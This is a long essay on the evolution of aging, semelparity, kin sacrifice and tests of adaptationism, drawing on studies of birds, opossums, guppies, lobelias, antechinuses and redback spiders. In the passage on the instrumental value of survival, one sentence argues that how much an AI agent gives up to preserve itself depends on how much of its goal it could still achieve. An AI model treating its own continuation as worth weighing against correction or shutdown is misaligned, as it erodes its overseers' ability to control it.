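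The 46 species suggest that Hamilton went too far in thinking his result made senescence inevitable. The force of selection determines how strongly selection opposes late deaths, but not how many mutations cause them or how much an animal would gain by doing less repair. An animal that keeps growing may also become harder to kill and produce more young each year. The force of selection on it then falls slowly with age, because so many of its births are still to come.

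Williams predicted in 1957 that senescence would occur only in organisms with a soma distinct from the cells that produce the next generation. The hydra, one of the species whose death rate stays level with age, fits this prediction. It is a small freshwater animal that can reproduce by budding, and it continually renews its body from stem cells, so the distinction hardly applies to it. Desert tortoises do have a distinct soma, so this reasoning does not explain why their death rate fell with age in the same comparison.

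The pattern is more uniform among mammals. In *Variation in actuarial senescence does not reflect life span variation across mammals*, Péron, Lemaître and colleagues (2019) used records of captive animals and found evidence that death rates rise with age across 96 species. But differences in this rise accounted for only 35–50% of the variation in lifespan between species, and differences earlier in life accounted for the rest. A short-lived species therefore does not necessarily age fast, although many tests of aging theory have treated short life and fast aging as the same.

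### Does danger make animals age faster?

Williams's most disputed prediction is that animals with high adult death rates should age faster than animals that live in safety.

The bird example shows why this seems plausible. If yearly survival is 90% instead of 80%, about 12% of expected births come after age 20, not 1%. A bird with the gene that kills at 20 loses that 12%. The gene's benefit in the first five years falls to about 1.2% of expected births, because those years contain a smaller share of lifetime births. The loss is now larger than the benefit, so selection removes the gene, which spread when survival was 80%.

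In 1993 the American zoologist Steven Austad tested the prediction with Virginia opossums. He put radio collars on females on Sapelo Island, off Georgia, and on the mainland in South Carolina. The island had been separate for several thousand years and lacked the opossums' main mammalian predators. Its opossums lived about a quarter longer on average than the mainland opossums and had smaller litters. The collagen in their tail tendons also aged more slowly. This matters because having fewer predators would lengthen the opossums' average life even if they aged at the same rate.

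A study of guppies had different results. David Reznick and colleagues collected guppies in Trinidad from streams with and without dangerous predators, and raised their descendants in the laboratory, where any lasting differences were likely to be inherited. They reported in 2004 that guppies from the dangerous streams had lower death rates and went on breeding longer than the others. Only their swimming performance declined faster with age, as Williams would have predicted.

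Each study has a weakness. Austad compared one island site with one mainland site, and the two could have differed in many ways besides predators. Moorad and colleagues add that we cannot tell from the absence of predators which ages they would have killed. In the guppy study, predators may catch mainly slow and frail fish, which would favor bodies that stay in good condition. Periodic heat favored the long-lived, stress-resistant worms in a similar way, but nobody has shown that predators have this effect on guppies.

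In 2000, Stephen Stearns and colleagues published a laboratory test that controlled more of these factors. They culled adult fruit flies at a high rate in some populations and a low rate in others, while keeping population density constant. After 50 generations, the two groups differed in lifespan by 7%. Moorad and colleagues call this difference modest and note that the culling spared the larvae, so the danger was not equal at all ages.

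### Why the mathematics gives three answers

The main dispute became whether danger has to fall unequally on different ages. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023) explains the question with an imaginary bat species and mouse species. In both, some individuals age so fast that they die after breeding once, and others can breed twice. A bat has a 60% chance of surviving to breed and, if it can breed twice, the same chance of surviving to breed again. For a mouse, both chances are 20%. Both species produce five young at a time.

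Being able to breed twice raises a bat's expected lifetime offspring by 60% and a mouse's by only 20%, yet selection against aging is equally strong in both species. With nothing to limit their numbers, the bats multiply three times as fast as the mice, so a year's delay in producing young reduces what those young add to population growth by a factor three times as large. This cancels the bats' larger gain in lifetime offspring, and in both species a population that can breed twice grows 17% faster than one that can't.

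The same cancellation happens in Hamilton's formula. If danger reduces everyone's survival by the same fraction every year, l(y) gets smaller, but the population also grows more slowly, which makes e^(−ry) larger by the same factor. S(x) does not change, so the danger does not affect selection for or against aging.

No population grows like this for long, and the result depends on what stops the growth. De Vries and colleagues simulated ten ways in which crowding might limit a population. In each, a type that never aged competed with a type that aged but produced more young.

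- When crowding reduced survival equally at all ages, outside danger made no difference to which type won.
- When crowding killed adults and spared the young, more danger favored the type that did not age, the opposite of what Williams predicted.
- When crowding reduced births or kept the young from establishing themselves, more danger favored the type that aged, as Williams predicted.

The comparison between birds with 80% and 90% survival matched Williams's expectation because it assumed that both populations were stable and that the second group really did survive better at every age. Under those assumptions, crowding must limit births or the survival of the very young. If crowding instead killed enough adults to bring the second group's survival back down to 80%, the gene that kills at 20 would spread in that group too.

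The ecologist Peter Abrams showed in 1993 that added danger could speed up or slow down the evolution of aging, depending on how crowding acts. Moorad and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2019 that Williams's prediction was wrong, and that only dangers that differ by age can affect the evolution of senescence. Day and Abrams (2020), in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams’ Hypothesis*, replied that the 2019 paper had misreported Abrams's findings. In their model, where neither danger nor crowding depends on age, Williams's prediction holds if crowding affects only fertility and fails if it affects only mortality.

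Day and Abrams have the stronger mathematical argument. Moorad and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that if fertility rises to make up for the added deaths, selection changes as Williams said it would, but they treated this as an extra assumption that Williams's defenders need. Something has to limit every population, though, so assuming instead that crowding acts through mortality adds just as much. Moorad and colleagues have a better case that Williams, who argued in words and not with a model, did not establish the prediction in general. They replied to their critics in Silvertown, Moorad and Promislow (2020), *George C. Williams’ problematic model of selection and senescence: Time to move on*.

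Work published since 2025 mostly accepts that the effect of outside danger on the evolution of aging depends on conditions. In the model in *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age*, outside danger changes selection on senescence only when crowding limits reproduction. *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, a review, gives the same conditions as de Vries and colleagues. *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging* adds that dangers concentrated at particular ages can strengthen or weaken selection for slower aging, and that biologists do not yet fully understand how the timing matters.

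Many comparisons between species do fit Williams's prediction. Flying mammals tend to outlive similar ones on the ground, and poisonous amphibians outlive harmless ones. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this may be indirect evidence that crowding usually harms the young. They may be right, but the suggestion has the same weakness as a constraint that a biologist adds after a model fails. Since the theory allows all three results, a match with one of them is good evidence only if somebody has measured how crowding acts in those species. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually haven't measured this.

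This dispute casts doubt on the inference that an animal living in danger will age fast, but not on the claim that selection weakens with age. Both sides use Hamilton's result, and work on late-breeding flies tested it directly.

### What a longer life is worth

All three theories are consistent with a body that lasts. Mutation accumulation needs only a supply of mutations that do harm late in life. The other two theories require that some gains in early vigor or breeding reduce health later in life, but this trade-off does not set a ceiling on lifespan. If a mutation stopped the bird from aging without any drawback, selection would favor it. Williams insisted that senescence is bad for the animal and that selection always opposes it directly. This selection is weak when the animal has few births left.

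In Bostrom's terms, survival has instrumental value under selection, as a means to reproduction, so selection favors less and less protection of the body as an animal's chances of reproducing again shrink. In the extreme case, an animal may do best to risk the rest of its life to breed once. By the same reasoning, how much an AI agent should give up to preserve itself depends on how much of its goal it could still achieve by continuing to exist.

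The opposite extreme is the ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 500 years. According to Moorad and colleagues, as few as 2% of adults die each year, though the young often fail to establish themselves. In a stable population with that adult death rate and equal births every year, 67% of a clam's expected births would come after its first 20 breeding years. The gene that spread among the birds would add about 0.3% to a clam's expected births but eliminate 67% of them.

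## Suicidal reproduction and the value of staying alive

A male brown antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, mates for a few days when he is about 11 months old and dies within three weeks. Pacific salmon and some giant mountain plants also breed once and die. Breeding itself brings on death in these animals and plants, whereas an aging body fails because selection does too little to preserve it. Such species are the hardest cases for the view that organisms generally try to stay alive.

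Some animals breed once and then die, which biologists call semelparity, while others breed repeatedly, which they call iteroparity. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, treat these as the ends of a continuum and place species along it by a parent's chance of surviving to breed again. They found reports of semelparity in about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or 0.5%.

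Robins are not semelparous, even if a cat kills one after her first brood, because many others breed again. Semelparity also differs from senescence, which happens even in animals that never breed. Dying on a schedule does not make an animal semelparous either. Adult mayflies have no working gut and starve within days, but a female may lay several clutches first, and laying them does not kill her. A worker bee that dies defending her nest is also a different case, because she dies for her relatives' offspring, not her own.

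### Cole's paradox

In 1954 the American ecologist Lamont Cole compared a plant that breeds once with one that lives forever. Suppose the first makes B seeds, all of which grow up and breed a year later. Its numbers multiply by B every year. The immortal plant makes b seeds a year and is still there itself, so its numbers multiply by b + 1. The two keep pace when

B = b + 1

An annual with 101 seeds does as well as an immortal plant with 100 seeds a year. Producing one more seed seems to take far fewer resources than maintaining a body that never dies, so Cole's result implied that almost every species should breed only once. Most species breed more than once, and this puzzle became known as Cole's paradox.

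Eric Charnov, who also worked out the marginal value theorem, resolved it with William Schaffer in 1973. Cole had assumed that no seeds die. Let C be a young organism's chance of surviving its first year, and P an adult's chance of surviving from one breeding season to the next. The single breeder now multiplies by CB and the repeat breeder by Cb + P, so breeding once wins only if

B − b > P/C

If adults have an 80% chance of surviving (P = 0.8) and young have a 10% chance (C = 0.1), the single breeder needs more than 8 extra offspring, because it takes eight young to replace one adult. If P is 0.2 and C is 0.5, it needs more than 0.4 extra offspring. In a stable population of repeat breeders, each produces 2 young a year in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so the single breeder needs five times as many young in the first case but only a quarter more in the second.

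This is the demographic model of semelparity. A second model, the reproductive effort model, can favor breeding once even when adults would otherwise survive well. Suppose an animal that uses half its reserves on breeding succeeds only a quarter as well as one that uses them all. Two half-efforts achieve half as much as one full effort, so the animal should use all its reserves at once. If half the reserves brought 70% of the success, two half-efforts would achieve 140% as much as one full effort, and an animal likely to survive should save some for later.

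### Lobelias on Mount Kenya

*Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias* (Young, 1990) tested both models on two closely related giant plants. Both take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes, turns its whole stem and root system into a flower spike that can exceed three meters, and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter ground and has several rosettes of leaves, and only the rosette that flowers dies.

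Because *L. keniensis* flowers many years apart, Young used a version of the demographic model that includes the interval, Z. In a stable population of plants that do not age, breeding once wins if it multiplies the seeds from one flowering by more than

1 / (1 − P^Z)

At his drier site, 98.4% of adults survived each year, and adults flowered about every 14 years. About 80% therefore lived from one flowering to the next, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.8), or five.

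| *L. keniensis* site | Adults followed | Deaths | Years between flowerings | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter | 97 | 9 in 8 years | 7–8 | 13-fold |
| Drier | 98 | 12 in 8 years | 14 | 5-fold |
| Very dry | 30 | 3 in 3.5 years | 16 | Under 3-fold |

(The survival and intervals that Young printed for the wetter site give about 11 or 12, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Young estimated the increase a plant could actually achieve by comparing the two species near the boundary between their habitats. There *L. telekii* produced three to four times as many seeds per flowering and a spike four to five times as heavy, so he put the increase at three- to fivefold. With an increase of that size, breeding once would be worse than breeding repeatedly at the wetter site, roughly equal at the drier one and better at the very dry one. The very dry site lies within the range of *L.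 telekii*, as the model predicts.

The test has weak points. The figure for the very dry site depends on three deaths, and the two species have diverged in other ways that could affect their seed production. But the prediction could easily have failed, since the survival rates and flowering intervals of one species could have put the break-even point in the wrong habitat.

The reproductive effort model also seemed to fit *L. telekii* at first, but Young concluded that the relationship between spike size and seed number was no evidence that selection favored ever greater effort. A spike twice as large carried about four times as many seeds, which is the accelerating return that the model requires, and a pollinator preference for tall spikes could have driven the plants toward ever larger ones. However, Young's earlier experiments had shown that pollinators did not limit the number of seeds,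 and the tallest spikes grew in the wettest soil. He concluded that the extra seeds came from better growing conditions.

### Dangerous journeys and hot summers

In animals, the demographic model works best where breeding exposes parents to an identifiable danger. Most salmon that breed once travel far upriver, and few would be likely to survive the journey twice. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe an analysis by Holly Kindsvater and colleagues of 363 populations from 13 species of salmon and their relatives. Semelparity had evolved where the risk of death from outside causes was high or where producing large eggs greatly reduced a female's survival. Salmon that breed once use more than 70% of their energy reserves to breed, while related species that breed repeatedly use less than 60%.

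Differences within a species are stronger evidence, because they rule out many other explanations. Female European conger eels migrate to the deep ocean to spawn, then die. The males already live there and breed more than once. Capelin, a small northern fish, breed once in populations that spawn in the deep ocean and repeatedly in those that spawn on beaches.

Female desert wood rats in Death Valley bred only once in years with hot summers, but more than once in cooler years. Larger females have more young, but in a hot summer they die after raising their litter. Felisa Smith and Charnov calculated that a smaller female could survive the heat but would leave fewer young over two seasons, so selection for reproduction favored a body too big to survive a hot summer.

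Breeding can also be very demanding without being fatal. An Antarctic sea star broods its young for months without eating and then needs two years to rebuild its reserves. Adults seldom die in the meantime, so natural selection favors recovering and breeding again.

### Males that die whether or not they mate

Antechinus males are a problem for the demographic model. In *Sperm competition drives the evolution of suicidal reproduction in mammals*, Fisher, Dickman and colleagues (2013) report that the males die in the breeding season because the mechanism that normally keeps stress hormones in check fails and their immune systems collapse. Rising testosterone at maturity triggers this failure, and it also lets a male go without food or sleep, burning muscle to fuel matings that last 12 to 14 hours each.

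A popular explanation is that the males die to leave more food for the young. National Geographic quotes the biologist Diana Fisher, who led the 2013 study, as saying that every documentary she had seen gave this account. But a male that survived would benefit from the food the others left and could breed again, so his descendants should replace theirs.

Fisher and colleagues proposed instead that the males die because of competition between them. They compared 52 species of insect-eating marsupials and found that breeding seasons were shorter where the yearly peak in prey was more predictable. A short season makes males compete for the same females at the same time, and the females mate with several males. Males were less likely to survive after mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations, both signs of competition between the sperm of rival males. In an earlier experiment,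 female brown antechinuses benefited from this competition, because the males with the most competitive sperm fathered the young that survived best.

Young, the lobelia researcher, thought the results might still fit the demographic model. He told National Geographic (2013) that a low chance of survival could have led the marsupials to suicidal mating in the first place. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez reject this because males and females share nests and home ranges, and some females live to breed in a second year. If the environment does not kill the females, they argue, it should not kill the males either.

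That argument holds only if the sexes face similar dangers, and published accounts disagree on whether they do. The National Geographic article on the documentaries says that males usually live outside the females' home ranges, so fathers would not compete with their own young for food. If that is right, males might face different dangers from females. The case for competition between males is good, but it rests mainly on correlations between species. The case against outside danger is weaker than the 2026 review suggests.

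Castration shows more directly that reproduction causes these deaths. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez write that only castrated male antechinuses can survive the breeding season. In 1961 the physiologist O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye salmon, could live to roughly twice the usual age if he removed their gonads before they matured. In a later experiment, researchers sterilized kokanee with a hormone and released them into a lake. Anglers and nets caught fewer of these fish than of the untreated ones, but some of the sterile fish lived longer than kokanee normally do.

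So these bodies can last longer. But castration doesn't show that selection favored the early death, since a castrated male leaves no descendants no matter how long he lives. An antechinus male that fails to find a female dies along with the rest, although he would lose nothing by waiting another year. The hormones start to rise before it is clear which males will mate, so the benefits to successful males have to outweigh the losses to the others.

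### Eaten while mating

During copulation, the male redback spider somersaults so that his abdomen lies against the female's fangs, and she eats him in about 65% of matings. *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) found that males that were eaten copulated for longer and fertilized more eggs, and that their mates were more likely to reject the next male. Andrade's laboratory at the University of Toronto Scarborough estimates that being eaten roughly doubles a male's overall paternity.

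Whether that is worth dying for depends on how many more chances to mate a surviving male could expect. In a field study, *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, Andrade (2003) found that more than 80% of males died without finding a potential mate, and that without cannibalism a male could expect fewer than one mating opportunity in his life.

Suppose a mating is worth 1 if the male survives it and 2 if he is eaten. If each later search for a mate has a 20% chance of success, a survivor can expect at most another 0.25 matings, for a total of 1.25. Being eaten therefore gives him more paternity than surviving, and would do so even if it raised his paternity from that mating by only 30%.

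The biologists Jutta Schneider and Lutz Fromhage questioned this account, objecting that if males rarely reach a female, they should not need such extreme ways of shutting out rivals. But males who rarely reach a female can still face rivals if enough of them set out. If ten males set out for each female and eight die on the way, two still arrive to compete for her. Fromhage and colleagues had also shown in a model that males can evolve to mate with only one female even when the search for mates isn't dangerous. Andrade's measurements show that the search is dangerous enough to favor self-sacrifice, but not that the danger was why it first evolved.

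Redback males (*L. hasselti*) do not always offer themselves as food. They also mate with immature females, which have not yet molted into adults. *Neutral fitness outcomes contradict inferences of sexual ‘coercion’* reports that 94% of males somersaulted with adult females, but only 12% did so in their first copulation with immature ones, and none of the immature females killed a male. The somersault may be harder in the position these matings require, so this difference alone does not show that males adjust their behavior to what they would gain.

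A male that does somersault brings about his own death, but he still delays it. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez describe how he draws his vital organs toward the front of his body while the female eats him from the other end, which lets him keep transferring sperm.

### Dying for relatives

A honeybee worker dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body. She will usually leave no offspring whether she stings or not.

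William Hamilton explained such behavior in 1964 with the condition now called Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping can spread if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipients have, and r measures how closely the helper and recipients are related. For full siblings in most animals, r is one half. If a young bird dies to save four full siblings, and each sibling goes on to have as many offspring as the bird would have had, rb is twice c.

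The British biologist Brian Charlesworth pointed out that if every bird with the gene dies this way before breeding, none passes it on, however many siblings they save. The gene can spread only if some carriers survive and breed without making the sacrifice. In a bee colony, these are the queens and the males, which carry genes for the workers' behavior without behaving that way themselves.

Because a worker has so few offspring to lose, c is close to zero. Her death can still be a net loss to the colony, which no longer gets the food she would have gathered. Self-sacrifice should therefore be more common among workers with less useful work ahead of them. In the termite *Neocapritermes taracua*, workers can burst and release a toxic liquid on an enemy. Jan Šobotník and colleagues reported in 2012 that older workers, whose worn jaws make them worse at gathering food, burst more readily and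 carry more of the material that makes the liquid toxic.

### Two ways to read the exceptions

On one reading, these cases refute the idea that organisms have a general tendency to preserve themselves. They do refute it as a claim about all organisms. As a claim about most of them it survives easily, since even ten times as many semelparous species would make up only 5% of the total. (The 2026 review's count leaves out animals that breed several times in one season and then die.)

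But counting species overstates the tendency. In most species survival and reproduction seldom conflict, so those species can't show whether selection favors survival for itself or only for the breeding it makes possible. Cases where the two conflict are more informative, and in those described above, selection favored reproduction over survival.

On the other reading, organisms preserve themselves to the extent that this helps them or their relatives reproduce. This explains why a lobelia stays alive for half a century before it flowers and dies, and why a male redback protects his organs while his mate eats him. It also predicts that exceptions will occur in dry habitats, on long migrations and in the sex that makes the journey, which can't be predicted from a general tendency to self-preservation with unexplained exceptions.

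The second reading is better, but only as a statement about what increases reproductive success on average. An individual male antechinus that dies without mating does not fit it, because his death helps no one reproduce.

### Predicted or fitted afterwards?

People knew that salmon die after spawning long before there was a theory of semelparity, so nobody predicted suicidal reproduction. But the second reading was more than an after-the-fact excuse, since Ronald Fisher had already asked in 1930 what circumstances would make it advantageous for an organism to put more of its resources into reproduction and fewer into its own body.

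Cole gave the first precise answer, but it did not fit the evidence, and Charnov and Schaffer repaired it by adding the deaths of the young. Although they made this change after the misfit, it is legitimate by the standard that applies to new constraints, because biologists can measure the survival rates P and C without knowing how often a species breeds.

The lobelia case comes closest to a prediction made before the data. Young published his formula in 1981 and waited for enough flowerings and deaths to test it. He already knew which species grew in the drier places, but not whether the break-even point would fall between them. *Ecology and Evolution of Long-lived Semelparous Plants* (1991) describes such plants as one of the few natural phenomena that have provided specific quantitative tests of mathematical evolutionary theory. For the redbacks, the explanation came after biologists had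 seen the somersault, but Andrade then measured the danger of searching separately, and a low figure would have counted against the explanation.

Biologists mostly fitted the marsupial explanation to the facts afterwards. An early account, from 1979, combined the short season with males' low chance of surviving to a second one. When biologists began to doubt that survival was so low, they kept the short season and turned to the reproductive effort model, which does not require outside danger. With both models available, almost any semelparous species is easy to explain, because biologists can apply the demographic model when adults face great danger and otherwise conclude that the returns on effort accelerate. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez acknowledge that they know of no thorough test of the reproductive effort model in animals.

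Their figures also show that biologists have proposed explanations for far more species than they have tested them on. Of the roughly 1,020 semelparous species with a proposed explanation, some 930 are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which share a single untested hypothesis about predators. Tests that compare related species and allow for their shared ancestry cover only four groups of animals, and none was designed to check all the predictions of the competing models.

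Williams suspected, wrongly, that once a semelparous species had evolved programmed death after breeding, it could not go back. Some octopuses have done so by laying their single lifetime supply of eggs in several batches, and in a species of golden orb-web spider, the male divides his one supply of sperm among up to four females.

Studies of the antechinus still lack a measurement of how many more young a male fathers as he puts more into mating. Accelerating returns would support the reproductive effort model. The present explanation would be doubtful if returns leveled off while males still had reserves, and a male that held back had a fair chance of breeding again the next year.

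## Testing whether selection generally produces optimal traits

Measuring how many young a male antechinus gains from extra effort would help explain why antechinus males die, but it would reveal very little about traits in general. To test whether selection usually produces the best available trait, biologists have to agree on what that claim means, which traits to examine and how closely a trait must match a prediction.

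### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three claims that people often defend together:

- **Empirical adaptationism:** selection is so powerful, and has so much variation to work on, that biologists can largely predict how traits evolve from selection alone.
- **Explanatory adaptationism:** the central question in biology is why organisms look designed and suit their surroundings, and selection answers it.
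- **Methodological adaptationism:** biologists do best to start by looking for adaptation and good design.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. The British biologist Richard Dawkins mostly defends the explanatory claim without the empirical one. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most genetic differences at the molecular level spread by chance, which conflicts with the view that selection is everywhere. Dawkins saw no threat in this, because nobody uses chance differences to explain eyes or wings. In his view, selection could account for just 1% of genetic change, provided that this 1% included everything that looks designed. Kimura thought a true theory of the other changes was valuable whether or not it concerned adaptation.

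A biologist could also accept empirical adaptationism without the explanatory kind, believing that selection shapes nearly every trait but denying that any one question is central to biology. George Williams may be an example of empirical adaptationism without the methodological kind. He favored explanations based on selection, but called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they have to. Methodological adaptationism without the empirical kind also makes sense. A biologist who thinks constraints are common may still look for good design first, because a departure from the optimum can expose a constraint that is otherwise hard to find.

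These claims need different kinds of evidence. Godfrey-Smith thinks explanatory adaptationism is partly a view about which questions matter, so no direct test on organisms could settle it. The methodological claim depends largely on whether the method works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and called adaptationist thinking "not optional" in biology. Godfrey-Smith compares Dennett's claim to one Immanuel Kant made in 1790, 69 years before Darwin published his theory, that nobody would ever explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without design.

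Only the empirical claim is directly about what organisms are like, so it is the one that biologists could test by measuring traits.

### Does theory guarantee an optimum?

If mathematics showed that selection always maximizes fitness, nobody would need to test the empirical claim trait by trait. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, can look like such a proof. In the simplest case, where offspring are exact copies of a single parent, average fitness w̄ rises each generation by

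Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here Var(w) is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives a rise of 0.5. The fitter type makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which brings the new average to 2.5. Since a variance cannot be negative, average fitness seems never to fall.

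Fisher's full theorem covers sexual reproduction, but its conclusion is weaker. In 1972 George Price showed that it describes only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection making some genes more common. It leaves out changes in those genes' effects on fitness. Fisher treated such changes as changes in the environment, even when the population's own evolution causes them.

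Suppose every tree in a wood is short and makes 100 seeds a year. A taller tree gets more light and makes 120, so height spreads. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light, and each makes only 80 seeds because it has to grow a longer trunk. Selection favored height throughout, but average seed production fell by a fifth.

Each tall tree may still be doing as well as it can, given its neighbors. But selection can also fail to optimize individuals, as the statistician Patrick Moran pointed out in 1964. When two genes jointly affect fitness, mating can break up good combinations, so average fitness can fall and the best combination may never spread through the whole population.

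In a simplified example, each animal has one copy of each of two genes and inherits them independently. Animals with the new version of both genes have a fitness of 1.5, those with the old version of both have a fitness of 1, and those with one new and one old version die before breeding. If the two surviving types are equally common, average fitness is 1.25, and selection raises the new type to 60% of the breeders. With random mating, 48% of matings are between unlike animals, and half the young from these matings inherit the fatal combination. Average fitness in the next generation therefore falls from 1.25 to 1.00.

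It recovers later if the new type is already common. If the new type is rare, nearly all its members mate with the old type, which halves their numbers each generation. Selection multiplies their numbers by 1.5, so they fall by a quarter each generation. The population keeps the worse pair of genes even though the better pair has appeared in it.

Adaptationists usually reply that mutation eventually removes such obstacles. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman (2001), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made this more precise by distinguishing short-term evolution, in which selection works on a fixed set of genotypes, from long-term evolution, in which new mutations keep changing the set. A mutation that moved the two genes next to each other on a chromosome would keep the good pair together, and the pair could then spread. Over many such episodes a population may reach an optimum,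 provided that the right mutations arise in time and the environment stays stable, but how often this happens in nature is an empirical question.

Dawkins had similarly argued that when a gene has one good effect and one bad, selection should favor other genes that separate the two effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the issue is whether mutation can produce such genes, since a gene's usefulness does not make it any more likely to arise.

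Alan Grafen, who named the phenotypic gambit, later tried to justify it mathematically in his formal Darwinism project. He proved several links between changes in gene frequencies and an individual's choice of the best option. Two of them together show that every individual has the best available option if and only if selection does not change gene frequencies and would favor no available mutant.

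These links do not show that a population will ever reach that state. In the two-gene example, selection still favors the rare pair, but mating keeps breaking it up, so the population does not meet Grafen's condition.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch concluded in 2016 that neither Price's reading of Fisher nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximization. He recommended looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that particular traits evolved under those conditions. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha also found no general theoretical guarantee that organisms behave as if maximizing fitness. He added that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits work together toward a single end.

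None of this shows that optimal traits are rare. Orzack and Sober argued that genetic theory gives no general reason either to expect an optimum or to rule one out, so biologists have to settle the question empirically.

### How to test one trait

Orzack and Sober based their test on three claims about a trait:

- **U:** selection played some role in its evolution.
- **I:** selection was an important cause.
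- **O:** selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal.

If O is true, so are I and U, but U can be true when I and O are false. Suppose one version of a gene raises fitness by one part in 10,000, which geneticists write as s = 0.0001. To judge whether selection matters, they calculate 2Ns, where N is roughly the number of breeding individuals. If N is 500, then 2Ns is 0.1, which is far enough below 1 that the outcome depends on chance, and only U is true. If N is 500,000, then 2Ns is 100, and selection is important. For the sickle-cell gene, I is true but O is false, because selection keeps the gene common but cannot give everyone exactly one copy.

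To test O, a biologist starts with a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. Orzack and Sober call this a "censored" model because it leaves out chance, mutation and the details of inheritance. It still includes background facts about the species, so a model of wasp body size, for instance, doesn't have to explain why no wasp is as big as a warbler.

The biologist then checks the model's predictions against measurements, using a standard chosen in advance, such as requiring the 95% confidence interval around the measured average to include the predicted value. Without such a standard, people can disagree about whether the same graph supports the model. One textbook said that data on wasp sex ratios matched the theory with "incredible precision", while one biologist saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

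The next step is to compare the optimality model with fuller models that add chance, mutation or genetic detail. If these additions would not significantly improve the predictions, selection is a sufficient explanation.

Finally, the biologist checks whether the model fits all individuals equally well, because an average can match the prediction even if no individual does, as with sex ratios.

The results allow these conclusions:

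| Match with the selection-only model | Individuals fit equally well | Individuals differ, or only averages are known |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted numbers | O | I |
| Predicted direction only | I | I |
| Neither | U at most | U at most |

### Two sets of studies out of hundreds

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish I from O. Most of the others compared a population average with a predicted direction, which can at best support I.

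One set, by Jane Brockmann, Dawkins and Grafen, was about the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. In her six-week adult life, a female decides about a dozen times whether to dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly in their mix. Orzack and Sober therefore accepted O for that population. The same model did not fit in Michigan.

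The other set was Orzack's own work on different strains of *Nasonia*. Most strains matched the predicted direction but not the predicted numbers, so the results supported I (selection was an important cause of the trait) but not O (the trait is optimal).

Even the New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a real difference. Over 12 decisions, a wasp that digs 60% of the time is hard to tell from one that digs 80%. Orzack and Sober recognized this problem and asked researchers to study similar numbers of individuals and observe each a similar number of times.

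A handful of cases can't settle a claim about most traits, so they proposed pooling many tests. They thought 40 or 50 suitable studies might be enough, and that if 45 out of 50 supported O, biologists could accept adaptationism. They suggested calling this the Adaptationism Project, after the Human Genome Project, and thought it might be possible within about ten years. They expected that many researchers already had suitable data on individuals but had never analyzed them this way. Nobody had carried out the test 28 years later, according to Zhang's *Empirical adaptationism revisited* (2022).

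### Objections to the test

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, argued that Orzack and Sober's test is biased toward adaptationism because it counts a case in adaptationism's favor if a model with only selection fits, even though a model with only chance might fit just as well. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the main statement of the test has this flaw, although Orzack and Sober say elsewhere in their paper that more evidence is needed when two models fit equally well. He suggests comparing models of similar complexity, some based on selection and others on chance or development, to see which kind usually predicts best. Keeping complexity similar would also prevent a model from doing better just because it has more adjustable parameters.

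Another difficulty is deciding how far back the model should start. Suppose a population has three versions of a trait, and the best one is rare and disappears by chance. Selection then spreads the second best. If the model starts after the loss, selection fully explains the outcome, and the trait is the best one available. If it starts earlier, chance was decisive because it eliminated the best version.

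A new mutation with a small fitness advantage s has only about a 2s chance of surviving its early generations, so a mutation that raises fitness by 1% is lost about 98% of the time.

Brandon and Rausher proposed starting each model when all the relevant versions existed. Zhang replies that the results would then cover very different periods. Around 2003, a laboratory population of *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, while the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have been adapting to dim blue light for 200 million years. He doubts that a success in one case should count as much as a success in the other.

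This is a serious problem for any attempt to add up how much of evolution is due to selection. It matters less for the narrower question of whether most present traits are the best of the recently available versions, because that question doesn't require comparing causes across different lengths of time.

The hardest problem is deciding which traits to test, because nobody can draw traits at random. If someone could draw 50 that way, even 33 optimal ones would be fairly good evidence that more than half of all traits are optimal. Random sampling requires knowing what counts as one trait and having a chance of picking each of them. Zhang points out that biologists don't agree on what counts as one trait, or on whether the eyes of two species are one trait or two. Many features can't enter the sample because nobody has yet identified them as traits.

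Using the traits biologists have already studied would not solve this. Biologists often choose to study feeding or mating behavior because it looks well designed, so a list of such traits will probably contain more optima than a fair sample would. If funders paid for more research on the role of chance in evolution instead, the list would contain fewer optima.

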